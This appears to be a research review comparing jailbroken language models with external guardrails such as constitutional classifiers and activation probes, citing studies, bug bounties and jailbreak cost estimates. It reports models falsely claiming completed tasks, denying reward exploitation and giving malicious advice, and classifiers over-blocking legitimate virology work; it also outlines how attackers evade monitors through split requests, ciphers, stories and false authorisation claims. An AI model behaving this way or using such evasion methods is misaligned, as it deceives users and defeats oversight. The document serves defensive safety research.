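*Different Paths to Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compares versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B that had lost their safeguards through one of three changes to their weights: fine-tuning on harmful answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, or removal of the refusal direction. All of them complied with harmful requests about equally often, scoring around 4.6 to 5 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5.

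The results may not carry over to prompts, which affect a model only while they are in the conversation. The comparison still shows how much models that look equally unsafe can differ. All figures in the table are percentages, and "false acceptance" is how often a model treated things that don't exist as real when asked about them.

| Test | Original | Refusal direction removed | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
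|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Qwen | 83.8 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 74.6 |
| School mathematics, Llama | 76.9 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 2.4 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 62.9 | 60.2 | 60.0 | 45.9 |
| Truthfulness, Llama | 55.0 | 50.8 | 45.0 | 41.4 |
| False acceptance, Qwen | 60.8 | 75.5 | 98.8 | 96.8 |
| False acceptance, Llama | 16.0 | 12.5 | 97.0 | 98.3 |

Reinforcement learning left Llama's mathematical ability intact, but the model now accepted almost any question about an invented thing and claimed to have completed tasks it had no means of doing. A capability test would have missed both changes. By contrast, removing the refusal direction had little effect on how often Llama rejected questions about invented things. That agrees with Joad and colleagues' finding that models without safety refusals often still admit what they can't do. Qwen fits this finding less well, since its acceptance of such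 questions rose by almost 15 points.

A jailbroken model can also stop accepting every request and still comply with most harmful ones. After some further training to admit its limits, the Llama model that had been through reinforcement learning accepted just 2% of the questions about invented things, but its rate of harmful compliance fell only from 80.7% to 75.6%.

Kabir and Tiganj also asked the models to assess harmful requests instead of answering them, judging whether each request broke safety policy, whether a safe assistant should refuse it, and how far it asked for usable harmful guidance. After reinforcement learning, Llama and Qwen both judged the requests much as the original models did, even though they complied when asked directly. Removing the refusal direction hardly affected these judgements in Llama but weakened them in Qwen. After fine-tuning, the judgements collapsed in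 both models.

Fine-tuning may not have destroyed the models' recognition of harm. The fine-tuned Llama model solved only 2.4% of school mathematics problems, so it may have been unable to complete an assessment. A prompt to reflect on safety standards first also lowered its average harmfulness from 4.9 to 2.5, which is evidence against a total loss. The same prompt lowered average harmfulness from 5.0 to 2.7 in the Llama model trained with reinforcement learning. The paper's summary presents reflection as much more effective after reinforcement learning, but in Llama the two effects were about the same size.

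To measure character, the researchers gave the models personality questionnaires designed for people. Fine-tuning changed the answers most. After reinforcement learning, Qwen's scores for broad traits such as extraversion stayed close to the originals, but its answers on narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy changed more. Reinforcement learning also noticeably changed Llama's answers on those three traits. Kabir and Tiganj treat the scores as a record of how models respond to standard questions, and don't claim that the models have human personalities.

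Restoring the original refusal direction brought back much of the refusal in models that had lost only that direction, some of it in models trained with reinforcement learning, and almost none in fine-tuned models. The same harmful behaviour therefore seems to have had different causes, some much more local than others.

The experiment covers two fairly small models, and the researchers didn't repeat the training to see how much the results varied. They also had to fine-tune for longer to reach comparable levels of harm, and the longer training made the damage worse. Some of the contrast may therefore come from the amount of training rather than the method.

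These profiles suggest a way to test jailbreak prompts. If a jailbroken Llama still rejected most questions about invented things, it would resemble the model without a refusal direction, as the targeted view predicts. If it accepted nearly all of them, the prompt would have changed more than the model's safety refusals.

### Answering everything and wishing harm

A model that never refuses isn't necessarily malicious. Wang and colleagues studied a helpful-only GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained without examples of refusal and rewarded for answering every request. They asked it 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. They found that 7% of its answers were misaligned. These fell into a few narrow areas, including suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and the model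 showed no general malice.

The same model became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned it on bad advice in a single subject, much as models did after learning to write insecure code. Such fine-tuning affected the ordinary, safety-trained GPT-4o to a similar degree. After training on incorrect advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The request was harmless, so a missing refusal can't explain that answer.

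This supports one claim of the targeted view, that a model can lack refusals and keep a mostly decent character. The separation isn't perfect. Wang and colleagues think the suicide suggestions were probably a side effect of training the model to answer everything.

Persona jailbreaks may come closer to broad misalignment. The toxic persona feature activates strongly on jailbreak prompts, especially those that try to change the assistant's character. Wang and colleagues point out that other jailbreaks work differently, for example by presenting a request as historical research or part of a story. If so, a persona prompt might make a model malicious in general, while a false pretext might leave it well-meaning but mistaken. But persona prompts often explicitly describe an unscrupulous character, and the feature could be responding to that description whether or not the model adopts the role.

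Whether a persona prompt succeeds can also depend on which characters the model has learned. Su and colleagues tested prompts that matched a malicious character. At most 1% obtained usable harmful answers from the original Llama and Qwen models, compared with 76% and 81% from the versions fine-tuned to have that character. In the fine-tuned Qwen, successful prompts also strongly activated a direction for "evil", whereas plain requests that the model refused did not. This difference is limited evidence about how the prompts worked, because the researchers averaged activations over the answers, and a harmful answer would probably activate such a direction more than a refusal in any case.

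Jailbreaking can also change how a model describes itself. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), three small models rated how conscious they were on a scale from 0 to 10, and jailbreaking raised the ratings by 6.69 points in Gemma 2 2B, 0.74 in Llama 3 8B and 0.22 in Gemma 2 9B. A new persona might explain the increase. But if developers had trained the models to deny being conscious, the denial might have been a kind of refusal, and disabling refusal would have removed it.

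### A second persona reading the same conversation

A jailbreak could change the character that answers the user but leave the model able to judge that answer. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about this in *Split Personality Training*. They trained a second "honest persona" using a small set of added weights, which stay off while the main model answers. The weights then switch on, and the honest persona reads the conversation and reports whether the main model did anything wrong.

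The honest persona can use what the model represents internally as well as the text. Dietz and colleagues showed this with a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in its reward system and to deny doing so. The honest persona caught 96.6% of the answers that exploited these quirks, while an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B with no knowledge of the quirks caught 46.1% of the same answers.

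The researchers then tried to jailbreak Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B, using an automated tester and two known types of jailbreak. They counted an attempt as successful if the main model gave harmful content and the honest persona approved the answer. The honest persona never failed in 30 attempts aimed only at the main model, but it did fail under attacks aimed at it directly.

The honest persona gave its verdict with the jailbreak prompt in its context. If a jailbreak changed everything a model computes from a conversation, we would expect the honest persona to be misled too. The result is therefore evidence against the strongest version of the holistic view, and it fits the finding that jailbroken models often still recognize harm.

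The experiment is less of a problem for the more moderate view that a jailbreak changes which persona is speaking. Switching on new weights and asking for an honest review changes the persona again, and there is no reason to expect the new persona to share the old one's aims. On this reading, the experiment shows that a jailbroken persona is easy to replace.

Thirty attempts without a failure are also compatible with a fairly high failure rate. If the attempts were independent and the true rate were 9.5%, they would still have a 5% chance of producing no failures, since 0.905³⁰ is about 0.05. The number of real tests may have been below 30, because any attempt that didn't jailbreak the main model gave the honest persona no harmful answer to catch. The honest persona's training had also included jailbreak attempts and malicious requests. It may not have needed its access to the model's internal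 state, because a harmful answer is usually obvious from the text.

The effects of a persona can still spread within a conversation, as the experiments on persona drift showed. In those experiments, the same persona could persist from one answer to the next, whereas Dietz and colleagues used a different persona to judge what the first had written.

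## How external guardrails differ from trained refusals

The honest persona could often report a harmful answer that the jailbroken model had just written, even though the two shared most of their weights. Some developers separate answering and reporting further by adding external guardrails.

A model trained to refuse uses the same activations to interpret the prompt, follow its instructions, stay in character and decide whether to help, so a jailbreak that changes any of the first three can also change the decision. An external guardrail only scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful in some specified way. Ordinary software then blocks the exchange if the score exceeds a threshold.

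### What each kind of guardrail reads

An input classifier screens the prompt and can stop an exchange before the main model writes anything, but it has to predict from the request what the answer would contain.

An output classifier reads the answer, usually while the main model is still writing it. If it reads only the answer, it isn't exposed to the persona or excuse in the prompt, but it can miss a harmful answer written in a private code that only the prompt explains. An exchange classifier avoids this problem by reading the prompt and answer together, which takes more computing power.

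A probe reads the main model's activations instead of its text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes that score every token as the model generates it, reusing computation the model has already done. Latent Guard is a similar detector that compares a request with the model's own representations of harm. Probes lie between refusals and external classifiers because the decision to block is made separately from the model but is based on its internal activations.

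### What the three views predict

If jailbreaks only disable refusal, as the targeted view holds, a separate classifier should stop most of them, because it has no refusal to disable. There is no particular reason a suffix tuned to weaken one model's refusal direction would lower another model's harm score. Probes on the main model should also work well, because that model should still recognize harm.

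If a jailbreak works by changing the main model's whole context, a separate classifier may still catch it. A prompt that turns the main model into an unscrupulous character won't necessarily do the same to the classifier, whose own instructions present the conversation as material to label. A false pretext is more dangerous because it could mislead both models, for example by making a request look like a safety exercise. Probes would be more vulnerable than separate classifiers because they read the main model's activations, which the new context may have changed.

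The coverage view gives less reason for optimism about external classifiers, since a classifier is also a trained model and can fail on formats missing from its training. It should add protection only where its training covers inputs that the main model's safety training doesn't. But developers can fill gaps in a classifier's training more freely, because training it on thousands of odd formats doesn't risk making the main model worse at conversation.

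All three views therefore expect guardrails to help. They differ over which attacks should get through.

### Training a classifier from a written policy

Anthropic's guardrails are the best documented. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for which kinds of content to block and which to allow. For chemical weapons, the rules block content about obtaining and purifying restricted chemicals but allow content about school chemistry and the properties of household products.

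A model without refusal training then wrote requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples, wrapped them in known jailbreaks, and had a model invent further attacks. They then fine-tuned smaller or similar-sized Claude models on the results.

At every token, the output classifier predicts from the text so far whether the whole answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as a prediction passes the threshold, but this can be too late. In a check of 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, 117 had already revealed harmful information when the output classifier stopped them.

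Each classifier also compensates for weaknesses in the other. Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up a code for the answer, since the output classifier might fail to decode an answer in that code.

### Attacks on the first version

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a subject. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model compared each answer with those from a model without safeguards, and an answer counted if it was at least half as detailed as theirs.

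An estimated 183 people took an active part, for a total of about 4,700 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report contained answers to more than five. The paper's count of universal jailbreaks is therefore zero, but Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers found one.

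Many of the most successful attacks rephrased a harmful question until it looked innocent, or produced very long answers that earned points from the grader without being very useful. None of the successful attacks used many-shot prompts or a well-known persona jailbreak, which work on models without classifiers but leave the harmful request undisguised. Both the targeted and holistic views would predict this, because these prompts change how the main model responds but give a classifier little reason to think the request is harmless. The comparison wasn't controlled, since participants chose their own methods and knew how the system was built.

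The researchers also reran a random tenth of the participants' prompts with different protections. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model without safety training and 14% for one with it. Adding an input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The rate was low even without safety training, probably because participants had changed their questions so much to get past the safeguards that the answers no longer contained what the grading criteria required. These prompts are therefore weak evidence of how well refusal training works against ordinary requests.

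The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website and apps, which made it too strict to use. To make a more practical version, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of harmless content, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller Claude model. This version cut the success rate of automated attacks about chemical weapons from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

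Those attacks included 5,681 attempts using techniques absent from the classifiers' training data, so the protection extended beyond familiar prompts. By contrast, when the team fine-tuned a model to refuse attacks that had succeeded, the training didn't reliably carry over, for example from text to code. The team reports this only as a preliminary finding, without figures. It suggests, but doesn't establish, that a narrow task may be easier to cover thoroughly than refusal in general.

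### Reading both sides of the conversation

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the main model to reassemble. They could also have the model disguise its answer by replacing dangerous terms with innocent ones.

The coverage view explains part of this, because the classifiers had not learned to recognise these forms. But more training would not fully solve the second problem. If an answer makes sense only with the prompt, an output classifier that never receives the prompt lacks the information to judge it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore switched to an exchange classifier.

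To reduce computation, they then arranged classifiers in a cascade, where a lightweight one checks everything and a better one checks only what the first flags. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't block the user, so the first stage can be oversensitive. The final version uses a probe as the first stage.

The table compares the systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that, on more than five of eight target questions, got at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

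| System | Computing cost, relative to input and output classifiers | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The savings in compute are large and easy to measure. The differences in robustness are less certain, because they rest on 13, 2, 5 and 1 vulnerabilities respectively. At the original design's rate, the 198,000 attempts on the final system would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and if discoveries were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and payments between some rounds.

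No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade without the probe. Zhu and colleagues report that automated attacks have also defeated deployed classifiers.

### How the probe works

The probe learns a direction in training and scores the main model's activations along it. It uses activations from every layer and gives a score at each token.

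One odd token could push the score up by accident, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged scores over 16 tokens during training. Averaging gives consistent evidence more weight than a single spike. If one token scores 16 and the other fifteen score 0, the average is 1, but if all sixteen score 4, the average is 4.

Another difficulty is that each training label applies to a whole conversation. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry question, but only one goes on to discuss weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards giving the shared opening a 50% chance of harm, although nothing harmful has happened yet. The researchers therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. The probe could then score the opening as harmless without much penalty.

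A probe takes very little computation to run. The researchers estimate that one for Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate model with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion. On roughly 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, their probe for Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost matching a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did.

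Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. The low miss rate supports this argument and fits the targeted view's prediction that signs of harm remain after a jailbreak. But the probe's training data included jailbreaks, and the probe processed the answers as well as the prompts. It could have detected harmful material in the answer even if the prompt had hidden the harm, as PAIR did in the experiments by Chua and colleagues.

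### Google DeepMind's probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash on the user's prompt only. The system allows prompts with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends uncertain ones to a separate Gemini model instructed to classify them.

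In their tests, sending about 8% of prompts to the separate model gave a lower error rate than either the probe or that model alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Such a cascade cost about a fiftieth as much as having Gemini 2.5 Flash classify everything. OpenAI also uses two stages, but Cunningham and colleagues note that its first stage checks whether a conversation is about a sensitive topic, such as biology, rather than whether it looks like a jailbreak.

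The Gemini experiments give unusually clear evidence of gaps in coverage. The probes in the table were trained on short prompts. The harmless long prompts in the test averaged over 900,000 tokens, and the long attacks were built in a similar way. "Narrative attacks" are requests that another model rewrote as part of a story. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Classifier | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Narrative attacks missed |
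|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 11.4 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 10.1 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Selected probe | 6.7 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 14.1 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its score over all tokens. If 100 tokens of a harmful request score 1 each and all other tokens score 0, the average is 0.5 in a prompt of 200 tokens but about 0.0001 in one of 900,000. The selected probe instead calculates a weighted average for each run of ten tokens and takes the highest, so it would give both prompts a score of 1.

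Taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, which offer more chances for a mistakenly high score. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens caught every long attack but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.

The selected probe missed twice as many narrative attacks as the separate classifier did. This fits the holistic view, if a story changes how the main model represents a request but has less effect on a model with a different task. However, another probe that read the same activations missed only 23.0% of the attacks, though it also flagged 12.8% of harmless security questions. Much of the evidence of harm was therefore still in the activations, but the selected probe didn't detect it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a classifier, missed 33.9%, so a separate model isn't reliably better against stories.

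Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not greatly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

### When both protections fail together

A harmful request succeeds only if it gets past both the refusal and the guardrail:

share that succeeds = share that beats refusal × share of those that the guardrail misses

Suppose a model fails to refuse 10% of attacks and an external classifier misses 5%. If the two fail independently, the classifier also misses 5% of the attacks the model doesn't refuse, so 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of all attacks succeed. But if the classifier misses 40% of those attacks, 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% succeed, eight times as many.

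Suppose that out of 1,000 attacks, 100 beat refusal and the classifier misses 50. If the classifier misses 5 of the 100 that beat refusal, the combined system lets through 5 attacks. If it misses 40 of those 100 and 10 of the other 900, the combined system lets through 40. Testing each protection separately would give the same miss rates in both cases, 10% for refusal and 5% for the classifier.

External guardrails and trained refusals probably fail on some of the same prompts. A request disguised as ordinary research may look harmless to any model, and a developer may train both protections on similar jailbreaks. Even if their failures were independent on a fixed set of attacks, they wouldn't stay independent once attackers searched for prompts that beat both and kept the ones that worked.

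In tests of the first Constitutional Classifiers, 14% of the sampled prompts succeeded against refusal training alone, and adding the input classifier cut that to 2%. The input classifier therefore missed roughly one in seven of the attacks that had beaten refusal training, and both classifiers together missed roughly one in 28. This prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so a usable system might do worse on the same prompts.

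Guardrails can also fail together. Cunningham and colleagues compared how their classifiers ranked jailbreak attempts and found that the probe agreed less with an external classifier than two external classifiers agreed with each other. The combination of the probe and the small external classifier also let through fewer attacks than the combination of two external classifiers. In the final system, when the probe flags an exchange, the combined score is:

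combined score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A strong signal from one can then make up for a weak signal from the other. The researchers chose the weights in their original comparison using the same attacks they tested on, which may exaggerate the benefit, although equal weights worked nearly as well. They compared guardrails only with one another, so they can't rule out that the probe's failures overlap more with failures of refusal than an external classifier's would. They might, because the probe reads activations from the model that has to refuse.

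### The cost of false positives

Nearly all requests to a popular chatbot are harmless, so even a very accurate classifier blocks many harmless ones. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would block 1,000 of every million harmless requests. If that traffic also contained 100 harmful requests and the classifier caught 95 of them, about 91% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

Developers weigh false alarms against missed attacks when they set a guardrail's threshold. Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much weight as a missed attack. They gave a false alarm on a harmless security question less weight than a missed attack, because those questions are rarer and harder to tell apart from real attacks.

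In a month of testing on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, Anthropic's probe sent about 5.5% of requests to the second stage for another check, and the full system refused 0.05%. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system, which had added refusals on 0.38% of traffic. The drop is only about a third when compared with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, which refused 0.073%. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both refused less often than the final system.

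An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are most affected. A biology classifier may almost never affect someone writing a cover letter but make a model useless to a virologist. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, including a "safety margin" of questions that were very probably harmless. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company later rewrote the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests. The new classifier still blocked professional work in fields such as virology and drug design.

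This flexibility is an advantage of guardrails. Anthropic could change what it blocked by retraining a small classifier, without retraining Fable 5 itself.

A block also disrupts the user less if they still get an answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, most blocked requests go to a less capable model, which answers in the same conversation. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user didn't write can trigger a block.

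### Guardrails that are switched off

A separate guardrail can fail because it isn't running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use disabled the biology classifiers on platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on models. It also disabled the logging that would have brought flagged conversations to anyone's attention. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and the model marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of those came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing.

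A smaller fault of the same kind appeared during the attacks on the first classifiers. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the output classifier had correctly flagged the answers. The software around it had kept releasing up to 128 more tokens after an answer was flagged.

Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so they don't depend on a separate program. This matters most for models that anyone can download, since whoever runs the model decides whether to run a classifier with it. Comparisons between products can therefore mix the two kinds of protection. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests downloadable models without safety classifiers but tests proprietary ones through their developers' own services.

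## How well the two kinds of protection hold in deployed systems

Most tests of commercial products measure refusals and guardrails together, because either may block a user's dangerous request. The Safety Index, which Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026, is one such test. It combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, and covers cyberattacks, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The company started with harms that almost everyone condemns and left out subjects like bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement.

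The score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests on the same subjects that it answers, and gives more weight to refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get the highest score. The company's own evaluation tests whether the model still refuses when common jailbreak techniques are used.

The Index also looks at whether the provider's interface blocked a request or the model itself refused. This matters because the Index tests only the proprietary models with their guardrails, so one of them could score higher because of a good classifier, even if its refusal training is no better.

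### Blocks by the interface and refusals by the model

Software accesses a commercial model through an interface called an API. When a guardrail blocks a request, the API can return a code giving the reason, which lets testers distinguish the block from a refusal the model wrote.

*RefusalBench* sent the same biology research prompts to 19 models in May 2026, and the share refused ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's API as elsewhere. For example, if other providers refused 10% of prompts, Anthropic's API would refuse about 70%. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of about 6 to 78 after accounting for similarities between answers from the same model. Because 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals carried the same policy code, the study attributes them to the route a request takes rather than to the models' weights.

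SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) separates the two protections more cleanly. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, tested versions of one OpenAI model with different safeguards. One of its benchmarks consists of requests for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards of either kind | 0% |
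| Early version, biology classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated version, biology classifiers off | 100% |
| Versions with full production safeguards | 100% |

The early version refused almost nothing with its classifiers off, although earlier OpenAI models had refused every request under the same conditions. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but still helped with the method, which a user might then have applied to the dangerous sequence. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied the updated version and released the model on 17 November.

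A test of the production system alone would not have revealed the missing refusals, because the classifiers blocked every request. The missing refusals would have mattered only if a jailbreak had gotten past the classifiers or OpenAI had turned them off for a trusted customer. A perfect score on a fixed set of requests also doesn't show how well either protection would resist someone searching for a jailbreak.

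Guardrails can also change after a model's release, so a measurement of a product can go out of date while the model keeps the same name. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark has 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and others harmless or borderline. In *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), the share of harmless prompts that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7% in one week, while it kept refusing about 99% of hazardous ones. Refusals of hazardous prompts by xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5% to about 80% in a month. Both shifts came from changes in blocking at the API. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 46% of hazardous prompts to 74%, and its refusals changed from replies written by the model to blocks by a classifier.

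### What it costs to find a jailbreak

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into components, wrote software to recombine them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. The estimate assumes the attacker has the same tools.

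Grok 4.5 cost $58 to jailbreak across every subject tested, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These prices are for an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, people with jailbreaking experience found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The prices are from July 2026, and developers have since released newer models.

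Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. Attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the rates were 1.4% and 5.7%. In a public contest in November 2026, success rates across 24 models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

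These rates look low, but attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be:

- 1 − 0.997⁵⁰, or about 14%, at a rate of 0.3%
- 1 − 0.971⁵⁰, or about 77%, at a rate of 2.9%
- 1 − 0.886⁵⁰, or more than 99%, at a rate of 11.4%

Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from their failures and developers can ban accounts that keep trying. Still, a small difference in the success rate per attempt can greatly change a persistent attacker's chance of eventually succeeding.

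The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to jailbreak a system. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that by December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so the jailbreak tax was small. But jailbreaking had come to require more effort. For biological misuse, the experts needed ten minutes to break one model's safeguards with a publicly known jailbreak, but over seven hours for another model, released six months later, which required a new jailbreak. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so expert hours may now be a less useful measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak.

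More capable models don't automatically have better safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much work developers put into their defences. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can read a cipher that the weaker model monitoring it can't. This gap could widen as models get better at reading ciphers.

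Developers' own tests of the strongest guardrails have produced similar results. SC Media, citing the system card in which Anthropic describes Fable 5's safety testing, reports that a public bug bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two that worked on specific, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced none.

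Many real attackers keep talking to a model after it refuses. Cisco tested 15 proprietary models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, and the models ranked differently under the two methods. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco's researchers also got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns. Success rates reached 88%, and no model resisted completely. These results are compatible with FAR.AI's failure to find universal jailbreaks for two models, because getting some answers is easier than finding one method that works on most requests.

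### Topics outside the guardrail

AISI found it much easier to jailbreak models on subjects other than biological misuse, partly because developers build some guardrails for a single subject, and partly because fewer people have a legitimate need for the most dangerous biology, so blocking it disrupts less legitimate work. Even on guarded subjects, AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. FAR.AI saw a similar difference in Grok 4.5, where a jailbreak for cyberattacks alone cost $24.

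Anthropic's published rules for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers list uses that the classifiers should always block, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems. They also list subjects outside the classifiers' scope, including scams, game cheating and the theft of cryptocurrency wallets. Separate classifiers cover some of these, and Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful. If no classifier covers a harmful request, the model's trained refusal is the main protection left during the conversation.

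When a guardrail applies, it can limit what an attacker gains without ending the conversation. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic explains that its cyber classifiers hand requests over to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. Mythos 5, the same model without this protection, scores far higher on tests such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). An attacker who fools Opus 4.8 after the handover still can't get help from the stronger model.

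### What a classifier can know about permission

Some requests are harmful only when the person making them lacks permission. A company may ask a professional tester to break into its network using the same methods as a criminal. As Anthropic puts it, the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

A user can falsely claim to be authorised. Both the model and a classifier receive that claim as text, and neither can check it with the company concerned. Suppose one in 100 people asking for an exploit is malicious, so the odds of malice are 1 to 99. If 60% of honest users mention their authorisation but only 10% of attackers claim to have it, the claim lowers those odds to 1 to 594. Once attackers learn to make the claim 60% of the time too, it no longer helps distinguish them from honest users, and the odds return to 1 to 99.

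More training data could teach a classifier to read an unfamiliar cipher, but not to recognize a false pretext, because the information it would need isn't in the conversation. A false pretext also fits the holistic view's prediction that changing the apparent situation could mislead both the main model and the guardrail.

Covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, suggest that users can still get past chatbots' safeguards by changing how they present themselves. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes four tests covering two scenarios, using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The chatbots refused at first but later gave information that the auditors judged viable for planning attacks. Brinsa argues that this happens because a safeguard relies on "a signal the attacker writes". Four tests are too few to show how often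 safeguards fail this way.

Developers can get better evidence from outside the conversation by checking who a customer is. Anthropic says it will block riskier security work on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. It has also released one model with two levels of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra restrictions in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has different safeguards. Whom to trust then depends partly on access controls, which a prompt can't change.

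### The Fable dispute

Soon after Fable 5's launch, an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic said this wasn't a real jailbreak. The two sides could disagree because there is no agreed standard for what counts as one. Wei and colleagues' definition includes any on-topic answer to a forbidden request, even if the answer is wrong or freely available elsewhere.

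On 12 June 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI. Anthropic said that to comply, it had to cut off all customers' access to Fable and Mythos. It called the matter a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access. An executive order earlier that month had set up voluntary testing of advanced models before release.

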